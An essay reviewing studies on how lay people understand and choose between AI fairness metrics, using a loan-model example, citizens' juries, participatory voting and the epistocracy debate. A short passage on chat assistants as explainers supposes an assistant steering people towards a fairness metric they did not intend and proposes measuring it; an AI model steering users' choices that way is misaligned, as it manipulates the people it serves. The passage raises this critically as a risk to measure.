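Psychologists disagree about why counts work. Fenwick and colleagues describe two theories. In one, people reason better with counts because they experience events in daily life that way. In the other, counts help because they make it clearer which groups are parts of which. The results in the table fit the second theory fairly well, since a tree helped even when it contained only probabilities, but counts helped more than the tree did. A bank can use both counts and trees without knowing which theory is right.

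Habit partly explains the remaining failures. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who received counts converted them back into probabilities before calculating. Asking for the answer in counts too, as "__ of __ approved applicants", might therefore help.

Training can also help a lot. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly inferred the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram, rising to 87% after they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. But gynaecologists have a professional reason to learn this and far more education than most loan applicants. These experiments also tested a single calculation, while someone choosing between fairness metrics has to compare two groups and then decide which comparison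 matters, so counts may help less there.

### One error rate in three formats

The loan model's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so it satisfies predictive equality. The bank could present this in at least three ways:

- As a formula, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.20 in Group A and in Group B.
- As counts, the model approves 8 of the 40 people in Group A who would not repay, and 14 of the 70 in Group B.
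- As consequences, 8 people in Group A and 14 in Group B get loans that they will fail to repay. They receive the money, but may end up with debt collectors and a bad credit record. The model refuses the other 32 and 56, who get neither the money nor the debt.

The formula makes it obvious that the rates are equal, at least to someone who can read it. But it doesn't show how many people are involved or that Group B has more non-payers.

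The counts show the sizes of the groups, which are the reason the metrics conflict. But they make it harder to see that the error rates are equal, because the reader has to divide. Someone who compares only the 8 with the 14 will correctly think that the model makes more mistakes of this kind in Group B, but may wrongly conclude that it violates predictive equality. Printing "20%" beside each count would prevent this.

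Describing the consequences helps readers see why the rate matters. It also prompts them to ask, as the other formats don't, whether a loan is good for someone who can't repay it. The bank has to word the consequences carefully, because "14 people get a chance" and "14 people fall into debt" describe the same decisions. This format also leaves out the 40 and the 70, so readers may compare the defaults with another number, such as the number of borrowers. They would then find that one in seven borrowers in Group A defaults (8 of 56) and more than one in three in Group B (14 of 38). That comparison tests for predictive parity, which the model fails.

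The formats also differ in how they describe a change the bank proposes. Under the stricter model, Group B's false positive rate falls from 0.20 to 0.06, or from 14 of 70 to 4 of 70. In terms of consequences, ten people in Group B who would have defaulted no longer get loans, and nobody else's decision changes. This description makes it clearest who is affected, but it omits the bank's reason for the change, which is that borrowers in both groups would then be equally likely to repay. Counts with percentages would probably work best for describing each model, and consequences for describing the difference between two models.

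### Plain labels and arrows

Experts usually present a model's errors in a confusion matrix, a table of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues first surveyed 102 lay people to find out what made this table hard to read. Of these, 98% had trouble with the terms, 54% were unsure in which direction to read the data, and 45% were confused by its layers. One person asked whether "positive" meant that a defendant was high risk or had reoffended.

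The researchers then showed 483 other people the results of a model that predicts reoffending. Each person saw either a standard matrix or one of four versions with plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended": the same matrix, a tree, a flow chart or a bar chart. Everyone answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants. In some, they had to find a number, and in others, compare groups or calculate a percentage. The last three were about how likely the model was to label a new defendant high risk if that person would not reoffend.

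| Version | Average score out of 11 | Rated easy to understand, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels produced the biggest improvement and cost nothing, but more than half of the gain came from questions that only required people to find a number. The labels made no significant difference to the comparison questions, which included the two percentages closest to fairness metrics.

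The flow chart did help with comparisons and predictions, but the evidence for it is weaker. It was one of three new diagrams, and even if none of them had any effect, there would be up to an 8% chance of at least one beating the relabelled matrix by this much. People also didn't find the flow chart easier than the relabelled matrix, perhaps because it was unfamiliar, so a team that chose the version people liked best would probably have rejected it.

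The direction of a chart also affects which fairness metric is easier to see. If a chart of the loan model starts with the decision, it splits Group B's 38 approvals into 24 people who would repay and 14 who would not, which is the split needed for predictive parity. If it starts with the outcome, it splits the 70 non-payers into 14 approvals and 56 refusals, which is the split needed for predictive equality. Shen and colleagues drew their tree and flow chart from the prediction to the outcome. People with the flow chart still did better on questions that ran from the outcome to the prediction, so a chart drawn in one direction doesn't make the other metric unreadable. But a bank that wants people to compare the two metrics should show both charts.

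### Letting people adjust the trade-off

A chart of one model can't show what people would have to give up to improve it. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) therefore generated many models for predicting reoffending and let people move between them. One control set how high a defendant's predicted risk had to be before the model labelled them likely to reoffend. Another moved along a curve on which any reduction in the gap between groups increased errors overall. The results appeared either as coloured dots, one per defendant, or as plain text.

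The researchers recruited people online, randomly assigned them to see the dots, the text or no display, and analysed the responses of 286. On the two test questions about trade-offs, people without a display got 36.7% right, compared with 55.8% with dots and 65.6% with text. The difference between dots and text wasn't statistically significant, so there is no evidence that a bank needs elaborate graphics. People with a display did much better on the questions than people without one, but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher.

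This is the most direct evidence that a presentation can help people understand trade-offs, but it has limits. The test had only two questions. People could use the display while answering, so the test didn't measure what they would remember later. Because the comparison group saw nothing, a printed table of five models might have helped just as much as the display's controls.

People who saw the trade-off still disagreed about it. About 22% chose the model with the smallest gap between groups, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. So some people want equality even when they can see that it increases errors, though they may not all have realised by how much. In Yu and colleagues' example, reducing the gap between black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 raises total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If these totals are out of the 3,000 defendants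 in the data on race, the more equal model is wrong 55% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A line on the display showing the expected number of errors from a coin toss would have been useful.

Yu and colleagues also changed the definition of fairness in their display, measuring the gap between groups by the number of errors because numbers are easier to explain than rates. The original loan model wrongly approves 8 people in Group A and 14 in Group B, and wrongly refuses 12 in Group A and 6 in Group B. It would have a gap of 6 on their measure, although it satisfies equalized odds exactly. This gap arises even though both groups have 100 people, because their base rates differ. Displays should therefore keep the rates and use counts to explain them.

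In 2019, MIT Technology Review published an online courtroom game based on a similar idea. Players move the risk score above which defendants stay in jail, and find they can't make the model fair to black and white defendants in every way at once. A game like this can reach far more people than a laboratory study. But players can finish it just by clicking, so the publisher would have to ask them a few questions afterwards to find out what they had learned.

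People can also compare outcomes without interactive controls. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues collected 106 responses about five rules for assigning 48 students to optional courses. Bar charts showed how likely students were to get a course that would make them very happy, slightly unhappy and so on. Most choices (77%) were for the two rules that protected the worst-off student. When the choice was about medical specialisms, people shifted towards giving priority to students with high grades. The researchers found fewer than five comments that suggested a misunderstanding, but they didn't test anyone's understanding. Only about 20% of participants had non-technical backgrounds, and some of the evidence that people understood the rules was their use of vocabulary from the descriptions, which they could have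 copied.

### Five days with expert witnesses

Citizens' juries give people far more time. A jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears from experts and deliberates before voting on a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. An independent panel checked the materials for bias. Two of the experts presented competing arguments, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped run the juries.

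The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. System A fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system an organisation should use in four situations.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
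| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing candidates for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for these differences. Some pointed out that rejected job applicants can use an explanation to improve, while patients mainly need the right diagnosis. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

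Five days of evidence and discussion probably helped, but the researchers report no test of comprehension, so nobody knows how much. The juries also had an easier task than choosing a fairness metric, because they faced only one trade-off, with each system's accuracy fixed in advance, and didn't have to work out how accuracy and explanations were related.

The results could also depend on which witnesses speak. For the medical situations, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who worked with stroke survivors. For the other two, they were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, and none were rejected applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. The juries also disagreed about recruitment despite seeing identical materials: 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B, while those in Manchester split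 evenly between all three systems. Jurors discussed the systems in small groups before voting, so a few persuasive people may have influenced many votes.

Juries are also expensive. Payments to jurors alone came to £18,900 for these two, and adding a short test at the start and end of the week would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

### Asking the public to help build a model

At the opposite extreme, researchers can describe each decision in a few sentences and collect votes from hundreds of people. Simson, Draxler and colleagues did this in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (2025), for a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They recruited people mainly through a website for music experiments, where participants first played a game in which they guessed which songs an AI had made. The analysis covers 517 people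 from around the world who answered at least one question about the model.

There were eight decisions. Four were about building the model:

- which racial and ethnic groups to include in the data;
- whether to use race and sex as features;
- how to process income;
- whether to use a simple model or a more complex one.

The other four were about checking it:

- which fairness metric to use;
- whether to compare every racial group or combine all minorities into one;
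- which people to test it on;
- whether to leave out of the test any groups that the participant had left out of the training data.

Together, the options allow 16,352 models and 48 ways of checking each one. The researchers trained every model and split each participant's single vote equally among the models that matched that person's answers. More precise answers matched fewer models, so each of those models received a larger share of the vote.

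The most popular way of checking the model was to keep all the racial groups separate and test it on the whole population. This is better than much expert practice, because researchers often combine minorities or leave them out. The most popular model included every group, used both race and sex, was the complex type and left income unchanged. It came close to the best available combinations of performance and fairness.

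That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people understood the consequences. They voted without seeing how any option affected the results, and a complex model trained on all the data might well have performed well whatever their reasons for choosing it. The second most popular choice of groups was to train the model only on data from white people. The votes alone don't show whether these participants misread the question, weren't taking it seriously or meant it. Simson and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution. They also showed a random half of the participants how large each group was, but this made almost no difference to the answers.

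For any given decision, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand it. But as with FairAware, these self-reports may not be reliable, and the researchers didn't test comprehension. Many participants also skipped questions or said they preferred not to answer.

The vote on fairness metrics was the least conclusive. Simson and colleagues thought the full list was too subtle, so they offered only equal sensitivity (the same formula as equal opportunity) and equal precision (the same formula as predictive parity). People split almost exactly in half. This could reflect real disagreement, but the result would be the same if everyone guessed. The researchers kept both metrics in their analysis, so public input narrowed down the models without settling which kind of fairness they should satisfy.

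### One metric first, then a question

The order in which people learn things may matter as much as the format. Verheyden and colleagues asked FairAware's users which pages had helped them most and least. Fourteen people called the page for adjusting the weights on four metrics one of the most helpful, often because it showed them how the weights worked. Eleven called it one of the least helpful, generally because they didn't yet understand the metrics. The researchers conclude that people should be comfortable with the basic results before they start changing anything. This is plausible, but it is based on users' comments, and the study didn't randomly vary the order.

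They also recommend keeping explanations available throughout, because users often had to go back to them. Of the 70 participants, 28 named the page of explanations as the most helpful. But those 28 averaged 45.0% on the test and everyone else averaged 45.3%, so finding the explanations helpful wasn't a sign of understanding them.

That is a good reason to build short questions into the tool. Verheyden and colleagues suggest asking users to predict whether a score would go up, go down or stay the same if one group's results got worse, and then explaining whatever they had misunderstood. For the loan model, a bank could start with the false positive rate alone, using the 14 of 70 people in Group B. It could then say that it plans to refuse ten of those 14 and ask two questions:

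1. Will the share of Group B's borrowers who repay go up, go down or stay the same? (It goes up, from 24 of 38 to 24 of 28.)
2. Will the share of Group B's applicants who get loans go up, go down or stay the same? (It goes down, from 38% to 28%.)

Someone guessing among the three answers would get both questions right only one time in nine. A person who gets one wrong could see the counts again and try a similar question with different numbers. The bank would introduce predictive parity and let them compare models only after that. This would take a few minutes and would test whether people can predict the effects of a change, not just read a score.

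### Chat assistants as explainers

A chat assistant could do some of this teaching. It could also help people turn ideas in everyday language into concrete criteria, as the participants did in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. It could work with thousands of people and switch from formulas to counts when someone gets a prediction wrong.

The assistant could also steer people towards a metric they didn't intend. Suppose someone tells it that people who deserve a loan should get one, whichever group they belong to. If "deserve" means that they would repay, the right metric is equal opportunity. If it means that they have enough savings, conditional statistical parity is closer. An assistant that suggested only equal opportunity would make this choice for the person, who might agree because the description sounded reasonable. It would be better to offer both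 metrics, show some applicants whose results would differ between them, and ask which result the person had in mind.

A bank could measure steering by randomly varying which metric the assistant explains first. If 50% of people choose equal opportunity when it comes first and 30% do when it comes last, the order alone changes the share by 20 percentage points. The bank should also have people answer the prediction questions without the assistant's help, because otherwise it would be testing the assistant's understanding as well as theirs.

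## Must people understand the mathematics to have a say?

A bank that tests whether people can predict a metric's effects has to decide what to do about those who fail. It could count their views anyway, teach them and test them again, give their views less weight or ignore them. The choice depends on why the people a model affects should have a say, so more evidence about comprehension won't settle it.

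In the literature on participation, Delgado and colleagues found two kinds of reason for asking people what they think, that it leads to better outcomes and that including them is simply right. Anyone who accepts only the first reason should worry a lot about misunderstandings, since a misinformed opinion could make the decision worse. Misunderstandings are less of a concern for someone who accepts only the second, but counting a person's vote for something they don't want would still be a poor way to respect them.

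### Deciding on equal footing

Luo and colleagues want lay stakeholders to choose features, metrics and thresholds on equal terms with experts. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) makes the weaker claim that lay people are "equally entitled to express their opinions". A bank could meet that standard by listening to lay people and then letting its data scientists decide.

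The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives an argument that would support the stronger claim. People disagree about how to arrange the things they share, everyone has a biased and incomplete understanding of other people's interests, and each person has an interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. Giving everybody an equal say achieves this even if people aren't well informed. Technical experts have a limited understanding of others' interests too, since a data scientist who knows the formula for equal opportunity may not know how a refusal affects a family.

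But somebody has to decide who gets an equal say. Gibin and colleagues interviewed an expert who had run workshops with both lenders and people a lending model might affect. The lenders wanted the AI to be systematic, while the clients wanted it to consider their personal situation and history. If each person has one vote, the result could depend on how many lenders and clients the organiser invites.

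An equal vote also doesn't help people who vote against their own aims. Suppose 100 applicants from Group B all want the group's approval rate to stay at 38% or rise. Seventy of them wrongly believe that predictive parity will achieve this and vote for it. The bank counts every vote equally and brings in the stricter model, and the approval rate falls to 28%, which none of the applicants wanted.

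People can make this mistake even when they are clear about their values. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, cites Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he believes it would break his fast, though Bullock says his religion permits it. A doctor can correct him without overriding his values, just as a researcher can tell an applicant what predictive parity would do to approval rates without overriding theirs.

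### Leaving the means to experts

Another option is to divide the work. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and that the state should work out how to achieve those aims. Some people may be better than others at thinking about aims, but in a diverse society there is no uncontroversial way to identify them.

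On this view, people can pursue their aims without understanding all the details. Christiano notes that 30% to 60% of people get basic survey questions about politics wrong, but that people do just as badly on questions about the food they eat and the machines they use. They still manage fairly well because they rely on doctors, mechanics and friends.

Applied to lending, this seems to mean that applicants should say what fairness is for and data scientists should pick the metric. That would leave data scientists to make value judgements, even when everyone agrees on the goal. Suppose applicants tell the bank to "treat the two groups equally". One data scientist takes this to mean predictive parity and introduces the stricter model, so ten people in Group B who would have defaulted no longer get loans. Another takes it to mean demographic parity and raises Group B's approvals to 56, which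 at best gives loans to six more people who would repay and 12 more who would not. Both followed the instruction. The difference in values shows only in who bears which errors, which the applicants never discussed.

Christiano's account partly deals with this, because it requires citizens' choices to be definite enough to guide policy. "Treat the two groups equally" is too vague to do that. "Approve the same share of each group among people who would repay" is much closer, but it is also a complete statement of the fairness metric called equal opportunity, so people who state their aim that precisely have already chosen the metric.

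So it makes sense for the public to choose the metric and for experts to do the work that follows. Experts can estimate error rates from incomplete records, judge whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce, and train a model that meets the metric with as few errors as possible. The public should also make some choices that look technical, such as what makes two applicants similar enough to deserve the same decision.

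Lay people can choose between fairness metrics without using formulas, though it takes more effort than choosing a slogan. Gibin and colleagues describe a method in which computer scientists picked suitable measures and broke them into simpler parts, and social scientists helped turn those parts into non-mathematical options. Then 48 stakeholders ranked four quantities that a model could equalise between groups: the approval rate, the true positive rate, the true negative rate and accuracy. For lending, they preferred equal true positive rates (equal opportunity). For identity checks, equal true positive rates, equal true negative rates and equal accuracy all did well. Equal approval rates (demographic parity) did worse in both cases.

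The ranking shows that people can express a preference between metrics in ordinary language, but not that they understood the options as the researchers intended. The options were also limited. In surveys and workshops for the same project, lay people asked for decisions to be flexible and to take account of personal circumstances, which none of the four options offers.

### Who explains the consequences?

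The division of labour also depends on someone explaining the experts' work honestly. Ivanković describes Christiano's answer as a chain of people who each understand part of what the previous person knows. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to citizens. For a loan model, the chain might run from a data scientist to a consumer organisation and then to applicants.

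Ivanković objects that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A bank can truthfully report that it approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, or that it refuses one in five of them. The first description will probably win more support, so whoever chooses the wording has some control over the result. Showing people both descriptions would help.

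In politics, rival parties, unions and newspapers have reasons to expose each other's misleading descriptions, and voters can punish a party that ignores their aims. These checks are only a partial remedy, but loan applicants lack them. Applicants may have only the bank's explanation, and they have no vote on who runs the bank.

Christiano adds that citizens need reasonable confidence that somebody is pursuing the aims they have chosen. That confidence is especially hard to get in lending. If applicants choose equal opportunity, the bank can't fully check whether it has complied, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. An independent statistician with access to the bank's records could at least tell applicants how uncertain the bank's estimates are.

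### Giving more weight to people who understand

Verheyden and colleagues propose that researchers weight each person's input by how well they do on a comprehension test when combining people's preferences into a shared policy. They worry that someone with a strong opinion and a mistaken idea of a metric could mislead a whole group. The example of the 70 misinformed votes shows why this concern is reasonable.

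But test scores rise with education. Suppose graduates average 0.60 on a comprehension test and people who didn't finish high school average 0.46, the same gap Saha and colleagues found. If the bank uses scores as weights, the average graduate counts about 30% more than the average person in the other group. Now suppose a panel has 44 graduates who want one metric and 56 people without a high school diploma who want another. The graduates win by 26.4 (44 × 0.60) to 25.8 (56 × 0.46), despite being the minority. Real opinions wouldn't divide so neatly by education, but any difference between the groups' views would shift the result in the graduates' favour.

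Even the 30% figure is arbitrary. Someone who guessed every answer on Saha and colleagues' second test would have scored about 0.42, so the bank might reasonably count only marks above that level. It might instead set a pass mark of 0.50 and ignore everyone below it. The last row of the table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the spread found in that study.

| Rule | Average weight of a graduate compared with someone who didn't finish high school |
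|---|---|
| Weight equals score | 1.3 times |
| Weight equals score minus 0.42 | 4.5 times |
| Full vote above 0.50, no vote below | 1.6 times |

The test can't determine which rule the bank should use, so whoever picks the rule decides how much less weight to give the people with the lowest scores.

The available tests also aren't good enough for this purpose. Verheyden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated a test of how well people understand fairness metrics. They describe two participants who lost marks for hesitancy despite otherwise insightful answers. One of them skipped a step because they were "not sure how to" do it. A weighting scheme would penalise such modesty.

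Scores on the FairAware test also didn't predict who would spot a bias, so the study gives no reason to think that reports of bias would be more accurate if they were weighted by comprehension. Weighting may make more sense when people choose between metrics, but the study didn't test that.

### The argument about epistocracy

Philosophers have had a similar debate about voting. Jason Brennan is the best-known defender of epistocracy, or rule by the well informed. In an article summarised by the economics website Econlib (2011), he argues that the law shouldn't let uninformed or irrational citizens vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

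David Estlund's main objection is that knowing better doesn't entitle a person to be in charge. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". In a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund discussed giving economists or college graduates more votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups would decide better for everyone. Estlund thinks this makes it wrong to expect all citizens to accept the groups' authority, even if the doubts are mistaken.

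Brennan agrees that expertise alone doesn't justify power, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from exercising it over others. This reply has some force in lending, because the choice of metric affects other applicants as well as the person choosing.

But if incompetence disqualifies lay people, it should disqualify professionals too. Professionals also have gaps in their knowledge, though different ones, and a fair comparison has to include them. HR employees did no better than job seekers on the FairAware test. Gibin and colleagues point out that organisations still widely use the 80% rule, even though passing it doesn't show that a system is fair. Data scientists would probably do better than lay people on a test of definitions, though neither Saha's nor Verheyden's team tested a group of professional data scientists. But choosing a metric well also requires judgement about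 whose errors matter most.

Epistocracy could also produce worse decisions. Ingham and Wiens argue that selecting voters by their observed competence may also select for other characteristics that lead them to vote badly. In lending, the people who do best on a test about metrics may be less likely to have been refused a loan. They could understand equal opportunity perfectly and still miss the problem with using telephone registration.

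The history of US voting restrictions is another reason for caution about making people pass a test before they have a say. Southern states once used literacy tests and poll taxes to restrict voting. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright's argument that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 improved the economic fortunes of black Southerners and of poor white people, many of whom the tests and taxes had also burdened. A quiz on a fairness dashboard has a much more innocent purpose, but the episode suggests that people who do badly on a test can still know how to advance their interests.

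Verheyden and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend for people whose job is to oversee a model. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and they argue that a confident user who has skimmed a dashboard without understanding its metrics doesn't provide that oversight. An employer can reasonably require an HR employee to pass a test before checking a hiring model, just as it can require a driver to have a licence. A job seeker's claim to a say is based instead on the fact that they may miss out on a job because of the model.

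### Teaching people until they pass

Verheyden and colleagues also suggest a less divisive option, which is to test people before a group discussion and briefly teach them whatever they have misunderstood. A bank could go further by teaching people until they can predict what each metric would do, then giving everyone who passes an equal vote. A similar proposal in the debate on epistocracy, the "enfranchisement lottery", would pick voters at random and have them study before an election.

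Teaching addresses the misunderstanding, while weighting leaves people misinformed and reduces their influence. Teaching needn't be very expensive either. At the £9 an hour that Verheyden and colleagues paid, three extra hours for 100 people would cost £2,700, plus the teachers' time.

A panel can still favour educated people if others drop out. Suppose it starts with 50 graduates and 50 people who didn't finish high school, and 20% of the graduates and 40% of the others leave before passing. Graduates then make up 57% of the panel (40 of 70), which gives them about the same share of the power as if the bank had used scores of 0.60 and 0.46 as weights. Paying people properly, offering sessions at different times and replacing those who leave with people from similar backgrounds would reduce the problem.

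Some people might never pass. The bank could let them choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as how many people in each group would get loans, or let them name someone they trust to vote on their behalf. Either would be better than giving them 0.46 of a vote.

Tests would also help the bank judge the process. Competence matters to Estlund. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he thinks a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to do better than a random choice. If most of a panel can't predict what the metrics would do, the bank has little reason to prefer the panel's vote to a coin toss. The bank should then postpone the vote and improve the teaching, without marking down individual members.

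### What a vote on metrics leaves out

A panel could understand every metric, choose one by a fair vote and still have no influence over what matters most to its members. Several of the experts whom Gibin and colleagues interviewed stressed that an unbiased system can be unfair because of its purpose. They considered facial recognition, for example, unfair regardless of any technical safeguards. A migrant in one of the workshops said of AI, "it's not fair that AI is judging". Asking that person to choose between equal opportunity and predictive parity would misrepresent their view, whichever they chose.

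Sloane and others, cited by Delgado and colleagues, distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data for a model are doing work, while people whose views a bank asks for before deciding for itself are being consulted. Participation as justice would have to change who holds power. Sloane and others also use the term "participation washing" for the danger that an organisation will use people's involvement to make a system look more legitimate without giving up any control.

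This criticism seems right about many projects, because Delgado and colleagues found that most consult people on details without letting them make the main design decisions. But that doesn't make choosing a metric pointless. The stricter model changes the decision for ten of every 100 applicants in Group B, or 10,000 people at a bank with 100,000 such applicants. If lay people refuse to take part because the question is too narrow, the bank will choose a metric without them.

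A bank could make the exercise more honest by asking the panel first whether it should use a model at all. To answer well, people need to know that the alternative, a human loan officer, can also be biased and faces the same conflicts between metrics. The bank should say in advance which decisions the panel will control, and publish its reasons if it departs from the result.

### Community auditors

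People can contribute to these broader questions without learning any metrics. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people recruited online to act as auditors of government AI systems. The study covered 13 uses, including allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud, and each participant assessed up to three. For each one, they read a description, rated how risky a mistake would be, and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

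In 81.5% of their responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk. Random guessing can score almost as high. If a list has 12 groups and four are at risk, someone who picks three at random will include at least one of the four about 75% of the time. On a more demanding measure, participants found an average of 52% of the at-risk groups. They usually noticed risks related to race and national origin, but often missed age (43%) and parental status (29%). A panel of several people would probably miss fewer groups, as long as its members didn't all overlook the same ones.

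Participants also gave higher risk ratings to systems that the researchers had judged more harmful. The effect was small, at 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale, so the systems judged most harmful would score only about half a point above those judged least harmful. The result shows some agreement between participants and researchers, but not that either was right.

General questions about fairness were less informative. In the survey, 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, and 49.5% agreed that algorithms should stick to their main goals and ignore those needs, so at least 39% agreed with both. Some may have misread a statement or interpreted "main goals" generously, but a bank couldn't base a policy on these answers.

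Jackson and colleagues conclude that audits should focus more on helping people deliberate and less on representing different demographic groups, because demographics didn't significantly predict risk ratings. That conclusion is too strong, because people from different groups can agree that a lending model is risky and still disagree about who should bear its errors. A sample of 110 could also miss moderate differences.

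The study also screened participants for comprehension. Before the audit, everyone watched a short video about AI bias, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either of two questions about it wrong. Participants also saw example answers from Eric, a fictional social worker, which may have prompted them to think about disadvantaged groups. The results therefore show what people can do with some preparation, but not what the excluded people would have noticed.

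### Consent, advice, veto and design authority

How much a person needs to understand depends on what power they have. A loan applicant might have any of four kinds.

| Power | What the applicant can do | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Refuse to let the model assess them | What it decides, what data it uses and what happens if they refuse |
| Advice | Tell the bank what they think | The question and their own experience |
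| Veto | Join others in blocking a change | Who gains and loses from the change, and what happens if they block it |
| Design authority | Join others in choosing features, metrics and thresholds | How each option affects each group, which metrics conflict and how uncertain the figures are |

People can give or withhold consent without knowing anything about metrics, but this gives them little protection if every bank uses a similar model. It also doesn't determine which metric the bank should use for everyone else.

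Giving advice requires the least understanding, because the bank can check a claim before acting on it. Someone who says that telephone registration is irrelevant to repaying a loan has given a useful reason, even if they can't define demographic parity. A comprehension test would be hard to justify here. But the bank can ignore the advice.

To use a veto, people have to be able to compare two outcomes. If the bank proposes the stricter model, they need to know who would lose their loans, and that the bank will keep its current model if they block the change. They can learn this from counts. But a veto favours the current model, so it is a poor tool for people who object to that model.

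Design authority requires the most knowledge, but not everyone needs to know everything. Company directors, with help from auditors, approve accounts they couldn't have prepared. A panel of applicants could likewise appoint its own statistician to explain the options, check the bank's figures and warn when a gap is too small to measure reliably. The panel should be able to dismiss that adviser, and at least some members need to understand the trade-offs well enough to notice when the advice doesn't match what the panel asked for.
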